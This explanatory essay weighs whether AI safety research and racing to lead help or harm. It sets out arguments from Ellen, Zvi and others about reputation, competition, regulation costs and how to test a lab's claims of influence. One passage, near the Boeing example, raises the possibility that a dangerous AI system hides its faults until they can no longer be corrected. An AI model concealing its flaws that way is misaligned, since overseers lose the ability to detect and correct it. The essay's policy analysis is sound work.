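A safety team can also improve a company's reputation more than it improves the company's products. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps companies building very general AI recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers. If safety work makes a product 10% less harmful per user but the company's better reputation brings in 30% more users, total harm from that product rises by 17% (0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17). Total harm across all products may still fall if the new users switched from a more dangerous product.

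A commenter replied that people who care less about safety would take the jobs instead. The companies would still advertise their safety, slightly less effectively, and fewer people inside would argue for caution. Similarly, if Anthropic had stayed away from the frontier, it could not have delayed a frontier model or let outsiders examine one.

Ellen answers that people who reason this way consider one person at a time. If a whole community stopped recommending jobs at these companies, the public would learn that people who care about safety no longer vouched for them. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours disagreed and continued to list such jobs. By boycotting the companies, the community would lose its say inside them, so a boycott makes sense only if public pressure would achieve more.

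In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi makes a related objection to Amodei's strategy. He argues that by racing to lead, Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices. Zvi thinks even Anthropic's best practices are woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them justifies encouraging the race. Even if rivals would have raced anyway, as a defender can reply, that doesn't explain why Anthropic has to be first. Zvi points out that Amodei accepts Anthropic could influence rivals from second place too.

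### Careful companies that fall behind

A company that makes real sacrifices for safety may lose the competitive position it hoped to use to influence others. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that, without regulation, careful companies adopt new safeguards and reckless ones don't. The reckless companies then have more capable models, it argues, which help them attract investment and improve their next models faster. The essay concludes that when regulation is weak, strong safety research would put a more reckless company in the lead than weak research would. It recommends spending more on lobbying and policy.

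How far a careful company falls behind depends on how much safeguards slow it down. Suppose a careful company and a reckless one start with equally capable models, and the reckless one doubles its models' capability every year. If the careful one multiplies its models' capability by 1.8 each year, it will have 59% of the reckless one's capability after five years. If it multiplies it by 1.98, it will have 95%.

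The blogger Scott Alexander estimates that safety regulation adds only 1% to 2% to training costs. *Contra Scott* replies that a budget leaves out the time people lose coordinating with one another. Its example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2.5% of the company's staff but slows the business by much more than that. The example is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure the delay at an AI company.

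The essay on advocacy lists several possible replies to its own argument. Reckless companies may adopt some of the safeguards, investors and businesses may prefer safer suppliers, and serious failures may slow down the companies that have them. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports the last reply, because the July breach and the September incident both interrupted its training.

But a company faces the consequences of an accident only after it happens. Homeland Security News Wire gives the example of Boeing, which caused deaths by hiding the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* warns that a dangerous AI system might also hide its faults until it was too late to correct them.

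Anthropic's success is some evidence that a careful company can survive. It completed the largest initial public offering on record even though the US government had designated it a supply-chain risk, which prevented federal contractors from using its products. However, it had dropped its pause pledge nine months earlier, so its success doesn't show what would have happened if it had kept the pledge and had to honour it.

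### Telling influence from rationalisation

A company that sincerely wants influence and one that mainly wants revenue would both say that they need to stay competitive. Their behaviour should differ when a safety practice becomes expensive. When a rival copies a practice, that is good evidence of influence if the rival gives something up to do so and acts before an accident, a law or a lawsuit forces it to. Few of the changes in 2026 clearly meet both conditions. OpenAI's acceptance of outside evaluators comes closest, but it happened two months after the breach.

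Researchers could also check whether influence depends on being first. The company with the most capable model has changed several times, so researchers could compare how often rivals copied Anthropic when it was ahead and when it was behind. If rivals copied it about as often in both cases, Anthropic would have less reason to accept risk in order to lead.

Amodei's claim about recruitment can also be tested. Anthropic could publish how many candidates named each practice and when rivals changed their own policies. Zvi suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, so rivals may get a false impression of how much it matters. Interviews with people who turned Anthropic down would help correct for this.

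The most useful evidence would be a company giving up its competitive position when its own stated conditions required it. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Outsiders can't check what the company believes, but they could check for a specific test result that it had said in advance would make it stop. Amodei has also said that Anthropic will extend the current delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If Anthropic published the standard it was trying to meet, its embedded evaluators could report whether it had met that standard before training began.
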